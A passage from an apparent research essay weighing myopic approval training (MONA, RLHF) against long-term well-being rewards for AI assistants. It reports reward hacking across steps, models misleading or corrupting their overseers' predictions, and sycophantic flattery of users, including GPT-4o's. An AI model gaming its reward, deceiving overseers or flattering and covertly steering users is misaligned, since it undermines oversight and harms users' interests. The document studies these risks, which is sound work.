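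RLHF on single replies already follows part of this recipe, since raters judge a reply before seeing its consequences and later rewards don't count. From this point of view, its short horizon is a safeguard, and the problem is how little raters foresee. CollabLLM also gives each reply one score, but it does so by simulating the rest of the conversation, so the score depends on what the assistant goes on to do. Farquhar and colleagues found that when approval depends on outcomes, exploitation of the reward over several steps can return, even with short-sighted optimisation.

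MONA relies on the overseer to predict later effects, which people have trouble doing. In the tutoring experiment by Shani and colleagues, telling a judge of single replies to consider the whole conversation was not enough. Liang and colleagues found that the assistant can corrupt the prediction. Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge that MONA leaves an incentive to mislead the overseer within a single step and cannot fix sycophancy in individual replies. It would therefore not have prevented a model from flattering users one reply at a time, as GPT-4o could.

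MONA also prevents a model from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues proposed it for future systems whose plans people could not evaluate. They did not recommend it for the systems of the time, because they thought those systems could do only limited harm. The shopping experiment, however, involved only a false statement about a television, not a plan that people could not evaluate.

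### Training for well-being

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) make the most direct case for longer-term rewards in *Position*. They want every provider to offer at least one widely accessible mode trained and tested for users' long-term well-being. Users would choose it for personal matters such as relationships and hard decisions, while immediate preference would remain a reasonable target for tasks like coding and summarising. They cite a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people readily followed an assistant's personal advice but their well-being did not improve.

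One example is a user who repeatedly asks for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. Each time, the assistant gives the comforting answer that the other person is probably just busy. No single answer is wrong, but over several weeks the answers can keep the user from looking at the situation honestly. A rater who compares two replies to one of these messages doesn't see that pattern.

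Anderson and colleagues describe three possible training signals, which require very different amounts of work. The least demanding scores each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as offering comfort without endorsing the user's interpretation. A value function for the conversation's eventual outcome takes more work. Comparing whole conversations by their results, such as less regret, takes the most and requires collecting information from users over time. They suggest using follow-up surveys first to evaluate assistants, and as a reward only once researchers have validated the surveys.

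The signal that is easiest to collect is compatible with MONA, because someone can judge those features without seeing the consequences. The two proposals conflict only when actual outcomes become the reward. A middle course is to use outcomes only to evaluate finished versions of the assistant. Suppose a provider randomly assigns users to two versions and asks about their life satisfaction three months later. If one version raises it by 0.05 standard deviations, the difference would equal two standard errors with about 3,200 people per version. Choosing between two finished versions puts far less optimization pressure on the survey than using it as the reward for thousands of updates. It also avoids most of the credit assignment problem, since the provider needs to know only which version was better, not which of several hundred replies made the difference.

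Anderson and colleagues respond to the charge of paternalism by making the mode optional and letting users decide how much the assistant should challenge them. An assistant that disagrees would briefly explain why, and the user could overrule it. They concede that default settings and labels can still steer people. Consent helps when the assistant disagrees openly, but users can't overrule an influence they haven't noticed, and a long-term reward might encourage that kind of influence. To protect privacy, they want follow-ups to be voluntary and minimal. Voluntary answers would be unrepresentative if the people who became most dependent on the assistant, or gave up on it, were the least likely to respond.

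To make their case, supporters of long-term rewards need a randomised trial showing that people do better with an assistant trained on such rewards than with one that differs only in its reward. The trial should include some outcomes that don't depend on what the assistant persuades users to believe, such as whether a repair took place, and should check whether users became more dependent. Anderson and colleagues have so far offered a research programme, not a trained assistant.

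Supporters of far-sighted approval need to show that overseers can tell in advance which replies will help. To test this, researchers could have overseers score replies to real requests, follow the users for several months, and compare the scores with the outcomes. If the scores predicted the outcomes well, developers could get most of the benefit of a long horizon without rewarding the assistant for its effects on the user. Otherwise, short-sighted training would keep undervaluing help that takes time to work.
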